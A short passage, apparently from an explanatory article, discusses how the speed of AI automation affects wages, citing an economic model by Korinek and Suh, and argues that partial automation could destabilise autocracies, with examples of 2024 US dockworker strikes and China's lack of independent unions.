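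The speed of automation also matters. Dorrell describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough. In the model, wages collapse once AI can do everything, and they can collapse even before that if automation outpaces investment in new machines and buildings. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, high costs and union resistance could slow automation.

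Partial automation could be more dangerous for an autocracy than no automation or full automation. Many people might already have lost their jobs or their hopes of a career, while dockers, power engineers and police officers could still bring the country to a halt. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment. China has no independent unions to organise such a strike, but its October guidelines suggest the government already worries about job losses.
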